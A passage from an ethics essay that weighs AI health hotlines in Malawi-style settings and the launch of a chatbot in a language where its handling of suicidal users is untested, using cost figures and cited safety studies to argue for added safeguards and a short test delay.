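People who fear exposure may stop calling. If 50 of the 500 people with emergencies stopped calling, eight or nine fewer would reach a clinic, even with nurses on the line. The company should therefore hire the nurses and stop selling records that could identify anyone. At the least, it should let callers refuse the sale and still get help. It may keep the records it needs to find errors, and it can share totals with the health ministry. The African's *One call away from a stronger health system* (2023) describes how Malawi's ministry uses hotline data to track cholera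 outbreaks.

A defender of the non-worseness claim would object that callers might rather have a service that sells their data than no service. The objection is good if the sale is the only way to pay for the nurses. Even then, callers have to know about the sale, and the company should first look for a less harmful source of money.

### If the government pays and audits

A ministry that pays for the service and audits it can monitor it and stop it, which supplies two of the missing protections. Malawi's hotline, which the ministry took over from the charity VillageReach in 2020, suggests a government can do this reasonably well. VillageReach (2023) reports that an outside evaluation found quality still strong a year later, though ministry departments made little use of the data, some staff had missed refresher training and budgeting remained difficult. The hotline's average quality score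 in 2023 was between 91% and 96%.

Auditors of an AI service should score emergencies separately. If the AI handled every call correctly except the 75 missed emergencies, it would score more than 99% overall, higher than the Malawian hotline, and still miss 15% of emergencies.

Public payment also affects which safeguards are affordable, because the ministry can compare nurses with other uses of the same money. Interviewees in *Can she make it?*, a study of rural Ghana, thought more than 70% of hospital referrals went unmet, mainly because transport was expensive or irregular. One described a woman who died at home because her family could not pay to take her 40 kilometres. In the invented case, 170 people the AI correctly refers cannot travel. If a return trip costs $20, $2,000 would bring 100 of them to the clinic and raise arrivals to 355, compared with 285 for the nurses.

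The ministry could therefore reasonably approve the AI without nurses if it spent the money on transport, since the service would help 185 people and harm 30. The company has less freedom to make that choice, because its own service keeps those 30 people at home. If the company can afford both nurses and transport, the ministry should ask it to pay for both.

Landes would probably disagree, because this verdict still takes the ministry's small budget as given. The company can partly answer her objection by adding its own money, as the phone company Airtel did for Malawi's hotline by paying for all incoming calls.

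### A chatbot in an untested language

In the second case, a developer has tested how its general chatbot responds to suicidal users in English. It now wants to launch the chatbot in another language without repeating the test. It expects 200,000 users a week, of whom 200, or one in 1,000, will mention suicidal thoughts. In the English test, 2% of replies were dangerous.

The developer required evidence about suicidal users before the English launch but requires none from speakers of the new language. This is a weaker safety requirement, even though the model and safeguards are the same, and even if the chatbot later proves equally safe.

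The reply would succeed if the English result carried over to other languages, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful requests in less-used languages were only weakly connected to the patterns inside a model that represent safety in English. This evidence is correlational. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) examined behaviour more directly and found that models' urgency ratings for the same crisis varied widely across languages, while human ratings stayed consistent.

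Even the English test may be less reassuring than it looks. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to an American crisis line. For one suicidal patient, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the description gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal test results. Newer models do better in some respects. Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, though some still helped users write farewell notes. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports other research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help.

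### What really prevents the test

Developers can run such tests in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how national AI safety institutes jointly tested models in ten languages and had people review the responses. Testing only in English would have missed some problems, such as Malay replies that slipped into a similar language.

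Realistic test material is harder to find. Translating the English test is cheap but may miss how local people talk about suicide. Recordings from a local helpline would be better, but callers have been promised confidentiality, as *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) notes about Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline. The developer can instead pay clinicians who speak the language to write conversations and grade the replies. If two clinicians each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 conversations, at $50 an hour, the work costs $10,000. That amount would hardly constrain a developer expecting 200,000 weekly users, so skipping the work would only save money.

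Having nowhere to send people is a more serious constraint. A country may have no crisis line, and the developer cannot quickly create one. But the developer can find out which hospitals or clinics accept people in crisis and include them in the chatbot's replies.

Users abroad may also have less legal recourse. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. A family in a country without usable courts may have no comparable way to sue.

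### Delay, a narrower service or immediate release

Suppose the test takes eight weeks. If the developer launches immediately and the chatbot is as safe as it is in English, about 32 suicidal users will get a dangerous reply in that time. If its error rate is 10%, about 160 will. Neither the developer nor the users know which figure is closer.

Immediate release benefits people who want help with schoolwork or letters, and a suicidal person might find the chatbot comforting. But *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that no prospective research has examined how chatbots affect young people's risk of suicide or their likelihood of seeking help. The developer therefore cannot count lives saved as a benefit of launching early. For most other users, waiting eight weeks is an inconvenience.

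A narrower service could answer ordinary questions and switch to fixed text, written by local experts, whenever a user mentioned suicide. But the chatbot would have to recognise such users in the untested language. If it recognised only 60% of them, 80 people a week would continue talking to the untested model. The fixed text may not help the users it recognised much either. In one study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported using a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

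Limiting the chatbot to everyday writing would not solve the problem, because a user could still ask it to write a farewell note. The developer could safely launch a much narrower product, such as a tool that translates product listings for shops and doesn't allow open conversation.

The best-supported choice for the full chatbot is a short delay with a fixed end. The developer could agree to launch if no more than 10 of the 300 test replies are dangerous. A chatbot as safe as the English version would pass about 96% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate would almost never pass. One with a 5% error rate would still pass about one time in nine, so the developer should keep checking real conversations after the launch. If the chatbot fails, the developer should fix it and test it again before launching.

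A supporter of the descriptive local standard might object that, where people have no crisis line, an untested chatbot is better than nothing, but nobody knows whether that is true without the test. A supporter of the worldwide best standard might also demand a crisis service as good as the one behind the English version. That would keep the chatbot out of some countries indefinitely because of a gap that its developer did not create and cannot close alone.

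The case for delay is weaker if many people already use the English product in their own language, which is often possible, because postponing the official launch would not protect them. The developer should add local emergency contacts for those users immediately, start the test, and not advertise the chatbot in that language until it passes.
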